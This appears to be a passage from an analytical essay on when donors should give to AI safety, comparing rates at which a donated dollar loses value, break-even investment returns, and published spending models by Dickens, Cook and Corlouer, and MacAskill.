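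Later events have partly supported Kaufman. Anthropic went public about seven months earlier than the forecasting market he cited had implied, at five times the $300 billion valuation he used. But most of its staff still cannot sell much of their stock, and AI safety funding roughly tripled in 2026, mostly because existing funders gave more. If others' gifts to a charity tripled, a $200,000 gift in 2025 would have done 2.8 times as much good as the same gift in 2026, before allowing for better opportunities.

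### One rate or a path of rates

Any constant rate is also misleading when funding jumps. In PierreChuzeville's main scenario, new money arrives mostly in 2028 and then stays level, while the field gradually learns to use it. The next table adds $1.5 billion a year from existing funders to this new money, starting from $1.6 billion in 2026. It is based on the assumptions that the slope is 1 and opportunities improve by 30% a year. The last column shows a constant decline of 14% a year, which reaches the same value in 2030.

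| Year | Total funding | Value of an extra dollar (2026 = 100) | Value with a constant 14% decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.6 billion | 100 | 100 |
| 2027 | $1.9 billion | 109 | 86 |
| 2028 | $8.3 billion | 33 | 74 |
| 2029 | $8.3 billion | 42 | 64 |
| 2030 | $8.3 billion | 55 | 55 |

The constant rate of 14% a year matches the total decline over the four years but is badly wrong for each individual year. A donor who waits from 2026 to 2027 gains 9% in impact per dollar instead of losing 14%, while waiting from 2027 to 2028 loses her 70%. After 2028, she would gain by waiting, because opportunities keep improving while funding stays the same.

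The later recovery depends on the assumed 30% rate, but PierreChuzeville's own figures suggest a faster one. The amount the field can use well rises from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035, or about 49% a year. The scenario includes no reason why the field would keep learning that quickly, and a long period of abundant funding could just as well make organisations wasteful.

The figure of $1.5 billion for 2027 may be too low. Coefficient Giving wrote in March that it wanted to prepare for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028 across all its causes. If existing funders gave $2.5 billion to AI safety in 2027 instead, a dollar would lose 29% of its value that year rather than gain 9%. A year-by-year path can be wrong too, but a donor can see which year is wrong and correct it without changing the rest.

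Most donors need only three or four yearly rates. They can estimate next year's rate from funders' announced plans, set a separate rate for the year when large shareholders begin to give, and use a long-run rate after that. To find the total decline over several years, they multiply the shares of value that remain after each year's decline. Three yearly declines of 30% leave 0.7³, or 34%, of the original value, so the total decline is 66%, not the 90% they would get by adding the rates.

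### Rates for different donors

A small donor should calculate the annual decline from the growth in everyone's giving, while a large funder should leave out the growth it would cause itself. Suppose Coefficient Giving gives $1 billion and other funders give $0.85 billion, and both amounts double next year. With a slope of 1 and unchanged opportunities, the small donor's dollar loses 50% of its value. To decide how much to move between years, Coefficient Giving should start with the decline if it kept giving $1 billion. Total funding would then grow from $1.85 billion to $2.7 billion, and a dollar would lose 31% of its value. The rest of the 50% decline would result from Coefficient Giving's decision to double its own giving.

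Some donors are useful mainly because they are not Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser notes that money from other funders is scarcer, so a donor who helps organisations that want more than one funder should calculate the rate from the growth in that money. In the bulletin, the total for funders other than Coefficient Giving with figures for both years grew from $157 million to about $436 million.

Even this total includes money from Coefficient Giving's main funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round. Tallinn supplied $34 million of that, about as much as the fund recommended in 2025, and the other $29 million came from Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Without Moskovitz's share, the other funders' giving grew by a factor of 2.6, close to Coefficient Giving's 2.4. Independent donors therefore seem to have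 faced roughly the same crowding as everyone else in 2026, or more, counting new funders such as Astralis.

For a donor in a neglected niche, the rate depends mostly on whether a large funder will enter it. Suppose a niche grant does 3 units of good per dollar and the field's marginal grant does 1, a gap consistent with the estimates from Coefficient Giving and from Todd in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*. Suppose also that the field's marginal grant falls to 0.7 over the next year. The niche grant stays at 3 if no large funder enters the niche, but also falls to 0.7 if one does.

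If there is a 25% chance that a large funder enters, the niche donor's dollar will do 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 2.4 units on average, a decline of 19%. If the chance is 50%, the average is 1.85 units, a decline of 38%. Her dollar would still do more than twice as much good as the field's marginal dollar, so a fast decline is a reason for her to give sooner rather than to leave the niche.

Large funders can enter a niche suddenly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $2–4 million through the Freedom Track of its 2026 round but recommended $31 million. An estimate of crowding there based on the fund's own forecast would have been too low by a factor of about ten.

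### Checking someone else's figure

- How long does the decline take? If a dollar will be worth half as much once Anthropic's staff start giving, the annual rate is 50% if that takes one year but 29% if it takes two.
- Does the figure already include better opportunities? A comparison of real marginal grants from two years does, while a calculation from funding totals alone does not.
- Did the same funders appear in both years' totals? New names can make a list grow faster than the field.
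- Where did the slope come from? If the estimator simply assumed logarithmic returns, the result is no evidence for them.
- What happens if the expected money never arrives? The estimator should average the value of a dollar across the possibilities, not the amount of funding.
- Whose dollar is it? A rate for a large funder's marginal grant may be far too high or too low for a donor with unusual opportunities.
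- Has the estimator already subtracted investment returns or added the hazard rate? If so, a donor who applies them again will count them twice.
- Is the rate believable over ten years? A decline of 25% a year leaves a dollar with 6% of its value, and a decline of 50% leaves it with 0.1%. An estimator who rejects that conclusion is probably describing a temporary surge in funding.

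## Using the rate in a spending model

Let r be a donor's yearly investment return, d the annual decline rate and h the hazard rate. Multiplying their effects, as for the donor with $1 million, shows that waiting a year does more good than giving now only if

(1 + r) × (1 − d) × (1 − h) > 1

Her **break-even return** is the value of r at which the two options are equally good, which is 1/((1 − d)(1 − h)) − 1. If the decline is 37.5%, she needs a return of 60% to break even, even with no hazard. If the decline is 25% and the hazard is 10%, she needs about 48%, since 1/(0.75 × 0.9) is about 1.48.

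| Decline rate | Break-even return, no hazard | 5% hazard | 10% hazard | 20% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 17% | 23% | 39% |
| 25% | 33% | 40% | 48% | 67% |
| 37.5% | 60% | 68% | 78% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 111% | 122% | 150% |

With a real return of 5%, waiting to donate makes sense only if marginal cost-effectiveness is falling by less than 4.8% a year. At the estimated fall of 52–63% in 2026, donors needed a return of 108–170% to break even by waiting, which ordinary investments rarely earn. Anthropic's valuation nearly quadrupled between early 2026 and its listing in November, so shareholders who waited may have come out ahead, although newly issued shares made their gains smaller than the rise in the company's value.

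Under logarithmic returns, with no hazard and no change in opportunities, the break-even return equals the growth rate of funding. If funding grows by a factor of g, each dollar does 1/g as much good, so a donor who waits needs g times as many dollars to break even. Her impact is proportional to her share of the field's funding. With funding growing 60%, she needs a 60% return if the slope is 1, but only 39% if it is 0.7.

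A donor who invests in AI companies should multiply her return by the share of its value that a dollar keeps in each scenario and then average the results, rather than multiply the two averages. Suppose AI shares are equally likely to triple or stay flat, and AI safety funding does the same because other donors own those shares. If the returns to funding are logarithmic, waiting is exactly as good as giving now in both cases. But her money doubles on average and a dollar keeps two thirds of its value on average, so multiplying the averages would make waiting look a third better than giving now.

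Checking only next year can also mislead her. Suppose the good a dollar does will halve next year and then grow 20% a year as opportunities expand to match the new money. With a 20% annual return and no hazard, waiting one year achieves 0.60 times as much as giving now, waiting two years 0.86 times, and waiting three years 1.24 times.

She can include other considerations as extra factors. If a year of research would help her find grants that are 10% better, her break-even return falls from 48% to 35%. If there is instead a 5% chance each year that she will lose interest in giving, the break-even return rises to 56%. In Forethought's July podcast, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson suggest that donors could protect against this danger, known as value drift, by irrevocably giving their money to an independent foundation.

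### A schedule for one large funder

A large funder's own spending affects the decline rate, so it has to choose a whole spending schedule. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) describes earlier work on this problem. Dickens and others argued for investing now and spending more later because discount rates are low. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a funder values later results less, for instance because a catastrophe might make them worthless. The economist Philip Trammell modelled patient philanthropists who face constant interest rates, diminishing returns and a low discount rate.

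A simple version of this kind of model shows where the slope matters. Suppose one funder supplies all the money, opportunities stay the same, the slope is η and the discount rate is δ. On the best schedule, the value of a marginal dollar falls at a rate of r − δ, so spending grows at a rate of (r − δ)/η. If capital grows at the same rate, the funder spends this share of it each year:

share = r − (r − δ)/η

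With a slope of 1, the share of capital to spend each year equals the discount rate, δ. A funder with a 5% discount rate should then spend 5% a year, whether its investments earn 3% or 30%. A steeper slope makes the best schedule more even, so a funder that would otherwise save heavily should spend more now, and one that would otherwise spend quickly should spend less now.

This differs from the small donor's problem. When other people's giving is growing, a steeper slope always gives her more reason to hurry.

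### Dickens's model

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, Dickens (2021) tested the intuition that a funder should spend faster if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming soon. In his model, one funder represents everyone who gives to AI safety. It decides once a decade for two centuries what share of its capital to spend on research. If total research spending reaches an unknown required amount before AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder's utility is the logarithm of its remaining capital. Otherwise, everyone dies and utility is zero.

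The date of AGI and the required amount of research both follow log-normal distributions, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. As with any problem of unknown difficulty, the value of a marginal dollar depends on the chance that it completes the required research. If X is total research spending and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the requirement, the slope is

η = 1 + ln(X / median requirement)/σ²

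If σ is 2.3, for example, the requirement has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of ten of its median. The slope is about 0.57 when the funder has spent a tenth of the median requirement, 1 at the median and 1.43 at ten times the median. This slope applies to cumulative spending. Within a single decade, returns don't diminish for any other reason, because Dickens assumes that money instantly buys research at any scale.

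| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate in the model |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | About 3% a year at its peak |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

These rates are low partly because the funder in the model values any capital left over after AGI arrives. A reader, William Kiely, objected that friendly AGI would bring a future of astronomical value, so altruists should just maximise the chance of getting it. An earlier version of the model did that. Like the current version, it implied faster spending when AGI is near, but spending was much higher each decade, and sometimes all the capital was spent at once around the decade of greatest risk. Dickens gave value to leftover capital because he thought this made a stronger test of the intuition, though not necessarily a more realistic model. For a donor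 who doesn't value leftover capital in this way, 5% isn't a reliable upper limit.

The unit of money may matter too, and the essay doesn't give it. If the funder has $10 billion left, the natural logarithm of that amount is 23 in dollars but 2.3 in billions of dollars. Since extinction has a utility of zero, survival looks ten times more valuable when the unit is dollars.

Another reader asked about labour, which he thought was scarcer than money. Dickens tried the model with 1% of the required labour, a 20% annual return on recruiting people and a median AGI date of 2050. The best plan was to spend everything on recruitment until 2050. Recruiting first is better here, even though AGI may well arrive before then, because the return is so high and so little has been done so far. The result also depends on new recruits being able to start useful research immediately.

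### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer also imagine a single funder, but it buys both research and influence over AI developers. With their main assumptions, the yearly change in each stock is

change in research = x^0.3 − 0.03 × research

change in influence = y^0.2 × influence^0.3 × c − 0.25 × influence

Here x and y are yearly spending on research and influence, and c measures how much influence a dollar buys as competition increases. Research loses 3% of its value each year and influence loses 25%.

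The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 correspond to slopes of 0.7 and 0.8 for each year's spending. Doubling a year's research spending makes an extra dollar 38% less valuable. Spreading $1 billion evenly over ten years therefore buys five times as much research as spending it all in one year, before any depreciation. In Dickens's model, both schedules would buy the same amount. Cook estimated the exponents himself and said he had spent at least five minutes on each of the model's inputs, "sometimes no more".

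Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, and the probability of success is an S-shaped function of it. Returns to preparedness increase until that probability reaches 50%, then diminish. An extra unit of preparedness raises the chance of success 2.8 times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 10%. For a field that starts with a low chance of success, these increasing returns can offset some or all of the diminishing returns to yearly spending.

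In the model, raising the starting budget from $2 billion to $4 billion adds 9.8 percentage points to the discounted chance of success, and raising it from $4 billion to $6 billion adds 6.9 points. These gains imply an overall slope of about 0.7, and the slope rises to about 0.9 at much larger budgets. Both slopes follow from Cook's guesses, so they are not independent evidence about AI safety.

The 6.9 points for $2 billion equal 345 basis points per $1 billion, which is 23 times the mid-2026 estimate for AI safety nonprofits. The difference is partly deliberate, because users are supposed to enter probabilities for a world in which their spending can affect the outcome. Scaling all the probabilities down would not change the best spending schedule.

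The funder starts with $4 billion, and its money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. The next table gives the average share of capital it should spend each year until 2030.

| Chance of success if AGI arrived immediately | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, and concluded that they should spend faster. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule was 39% better in the medium case with a median date of 2030, but less than 2% better in the hard case with a median date of 2050.

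Cook later varied nearly all the inputs at random. The best constant rate was then only 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He ran few samples and warned that more would give a more reliable answer. A constant rate must also suit later decades, so it should be lower than the best rate for a decade in which AGI may be close.

The starting budget soon became outdated. Cook had estimated that effective altruist donors had $32.3 billion, including Bankman-Fried's $17 billion, but FTX collapsed within weeks of the essay's publication.

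#### What Trammell found

Trammell sent Cook several pages of comments after a quick read. He thought the approach was reasonable for a funder that controls the entire AI safety budget, but that the model had mistakes large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable.

One mistake concerned the "fire alarm", an optional last period in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive. Cook and Corlouer wanted money to buy much less research during this period, so they lowered the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. But the effect depends on the unit of money. If the funder spends $100 million and counts in millions, output falls by 68%, from 100^0.3 to 100^0.05. If it counts in billions, the same change raises output by 78%, because a smaller exponent makes a number below 1 larger.

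Cook replied that the main results included no spending after the alarm, and that he had measured spending in millions, which avoided the reversal. He planned to keep the exponent the same in both periods and multiply output by a constant instead. That would solve the problem, but the essay's estimates of how much a fire alarm helps (36% or 56% more utility, depending on the alarm's length) still depend on an arbitrary unit. Cook had not yet checked the other errors that Trammell reported.

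Trammell also questioned the assumption of a single funder. When several funders respond to one another, the problem becomes a game. If one announces an extra $50 million this year, another may save $50 million instead of spending it, leaving total spending unchanged. Trammell had modelled donors in this way and thought it partly explained why he reached different conclusions. Cook thought that AI safety donors shared a goal closely enough for one funder to be a fair approximation. That approximation seems less convincing now that thousands of shareholders will soon make their own decisions.

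Another reader thought lowering the funding bar as far as the model implied would clearly be a terrible idea, and wondered which assumption was wrong. He suspected that extra spending might do harm by giving the community a reputation for extravagance, or that funders had already supported every worthwhile project. In the model, an extra dollar always does some good, however much the funder spends.

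### Counting the same loss twice

A funder using such a model shouldn't add the field's whole decline rate to its discount rate. Suppose the slope is 1 and the discount rate is 5%, so the simple formula implies spending 5% of capital a year. If marginal cost-effectiveness is falling by 25% a year and the funder adds this to the discount rate, it will spend 30% instead. But if the fall results from the funder's own growing budget, the formula already includes it and 5% was correct.

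If marginal cost-effectiveness falls because of other donors' giving, the original model omitted that giving, and the funder may need to spend faster. The funder should add those donors' expected giving to total spending and recalculate, rather than subtract a fixed percentage from the value of later dollars. Otherwise it will treat a one-time increase in funding as a decline that continues every year.

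The error can be large even over one year. Under logarithmic returns, 60% growth in total spending leaves a dollar with 62.5% of its value. If the model already calculates this and the user also applies a 37.5% decline rate, the dollar appears to keep only 39% of its value, and the break-even return rises from 60% to 156%.

The arrival of AI causes a similar problem. Suppose an adviser says that a donor should expect $1 to do 30% less good next year, and that this includes a 10% chance that AI arrives first and makes the dollar useless. If AI doesn't arrive, the dollar keeps 0.7/0.9, or 78%, of its value, so the decline rate for the formula is 22%. Using 30% along with a 10% hazard would count the arrival of AI twice and raise the break-even return from 43% to 59%.

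Dickens's model and Cook and Corlouer's model already include a probability of AGI in each period, so users should not add a hazard rate for it. Cook and Corlouer's 2% discount rate covers other catastrophes that might make safety work useless. They suggest it can also represent the chance that someone else solves the problem, though they have doubts about using it that way.

For their competition factor, they estimated that a dollar bought 90% as much influence in 2017 as in 2015, and 60% as much in 2022, which is a fall of about 8% a year between 2017 and 2022. Someone who estimates that policy opportunities are declining because more groups want to influence AI companies should change this factor rather than the discount rate.

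An individual donor also shouldn't use the 20% growth rate as her investment return, because it measures the growth of all effective altruist wealth, including money from new donors. New donors add to the capital of a funder that represents all donors, but they lower the value of each dollar she gives.

### Save for the intelligence explosion, or spend by 2029?

MacAskill suggests that a large donor give away only 5% of her budget before the end of 2029, compared with Carol N's 30–50%. His figure comes from a draft that is apparently still unpublished, and he may still change it. Forethought's web page listing his articles (*William MacAskill*) included nothing on when to give as of 29 November 2026, and Forethought's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum up to early October don't include the draft either.

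MacAskill's position implies a maximum decline rate. If a donor's money grows tenfold before the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly accelerates its own progress), waiting is better only if a dollar then does more than a tenth as much good as a dollar now. In Carol N's example, total philanthropic funding rises from $2 billion to $1 trillion a year, a factor of 500. Under her rule of proportional impact, a dollar then does 99.8% less good. The next table converts both declines to yearly rates, assuming no hazard because MacAskill expects money to remain useful during the explosion.

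| Position | Yearly decline if it takes three years | If it takes five years |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, with tenfold returns | Below 54% | Below 37% |
| MacAskill, with hundredfold returns | Below 78% | Below 60% |
| Carol N's example | 87% | 71% |

A spending model will probably overstate the value of waiting if it combines a tenfold rise in AI shares with the rate of decline from an ordinary year. If AI shares rise that much, so does the wealth of many other donors, and funding will probably grow much faster than usual. For example, a decline of 33% a year, which is plausible for an ordinary year, would mean that a dollar does 30% as much good after three years. If the donor's money grew tenfold in that time, the model would show waiting doing three times as much good as giving now.

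Carol N's factor of 500 combines a tenfold rise in AI shares with a fiftyfold increase in funding, from $2 billion to $100 billion at current share prices, as the shares' owners begin to give. Under logarithmic returns, the tenfold rise cancels out for a donor who owns the same shares. The new giving cuts her impact by 98%, and would do so even if the shares rose a hundredfold.

The $100 billion is the top of a published range. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth may add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy. In the conversation in Asterisk, Reich thought this estimate could be radically too high or too low. Ransohoff assumes that owners will give away around 10% of their philanthropic capital a year. At 1.25%, the middle of Reich's range for earlier booms, the $100 billion would be $12.5 billion.

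The next table shows how much good the donor does by waiting, as a percentage of the good she would do by giving now, if all AI shares, including hers, rise tenfold. The starting point is still Carol N's $2 billion.

| New donors' yearly giving, at current share prices | Slope 0.5 | Slope 0.7 | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 45% | 13% | 2% |
| $37 billion | 74% | 26% | 5% |
| $12.5 billion | 126% | 55% | 16% |

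Waiting is better only if returns diminish slowly and the new donors are slow to give. Informed guesses put the slope for AI safety at roughly 0.7 to 1.3, and in that range giving now is better in every row. But all these figures apply the formula to funding increases far larger than any in the field's history. They also assume that new donors support the same kinds of work as she does.

MacAskill's best reply is that AI labour would remove the hiring bottleneck, so present opportunities are a poor guide to what money can buy later. He also expects "crazy philanthropic bargains" for people who adapt faster than large institutions. If a dollar spent later is worth more than a tenth as much as one spent now, a tenfold return would justify waiting. On the mid-2026 estimator's figures, however, a dollar saved for AI labour would keep only about 3% of the value of one given to nonprofits today.

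The two sides may also disagree about what the money is for. In a forum comment, Carol N explains that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary hugely in value, so improving them could matter more than preventing extinction. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast episode with MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor, discusses problems other than AI takeover that could affect how good those futures are. New AI safety money might not crowd out a donor who funds work on these problems. A donor who mainly wants to prevent a takeover should use a much higher hazard rate than MacAskill's.

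The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by a commenter, argues the opposite. He expects that by the time MacAskill's donor spends her money, either humanity will have lost or it will be winning, with plenty of funding and no high-leverage opportunities left. He also worries that investing in AI speeds up the problem. In terms of the break-even rule, he expects either the hazard or the decline to eliminate nearly all the value of waiting.

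Carol N's best reply is that new organisations need years to decide what to do, build trust and become credible, and that donors need practice at giving. She doubts that a donor can move quickly from small sums to huge ones, though she names the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who has. She also finds it odd to wait until AI is stronger and then give it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, which seems to her like letting AI take over.

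MacAskill partly agrees about preparation. He says it will often look best to spend now in ways that help a donor give more effectively at the crucial time. He also says good opportunities today may total hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carol N thinks ordinary grants to young organisations already do much of this preparation. MacAskill also worries that his whole argument could fail if philanthropy can grow only through real-world experience that AI labour cannot speed up.

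His returns are also open to doubt. He argues that the market does not seem to have priced in transformative AI. One of Carol N's readers replied that if outsized returns were that easy, everyone in a position to follow his advice should start a trading firm instead. If a donor can expect a return of only 10% a year, waiting makes sense only if marginal cost-effectiveness declines by less than about 9% a year, even with no hazard.

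High returns alone would not justify saving 95%. If one donor supplies all the money for a cause both now and during the intelligence explosion, and opportunities are equally good in both periods, she should spend half her budget now when the slope is 1, whatever return she expects. With tenfold returns, she should spend 27% now if the slope is 0.7 and 9% if it is 0.5. For 5% to be right with tenfold returns and a slope of 0.7, later opportunities would have to be about four times as good at any given level of funding.

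A spending rate that is right for one donor may not be right for all donors together. The mid-2026 estimator's guess about Anthropic wealth implies that $105 billion will eventually go to AI safety. If the owners of that money spent 5% of it over three years, they would give $1.75 billion a year, slightly more than all donors are giving to AI safety nonprofits in 2026. If they spent 30–50% over the same period, they would give $10.5–17.5 billion a year. Added to existing giving, that would bring the total to 7.6–12 times its present level, and under logarithmic returns an extra dollar would do 87–92% less good than it does now.
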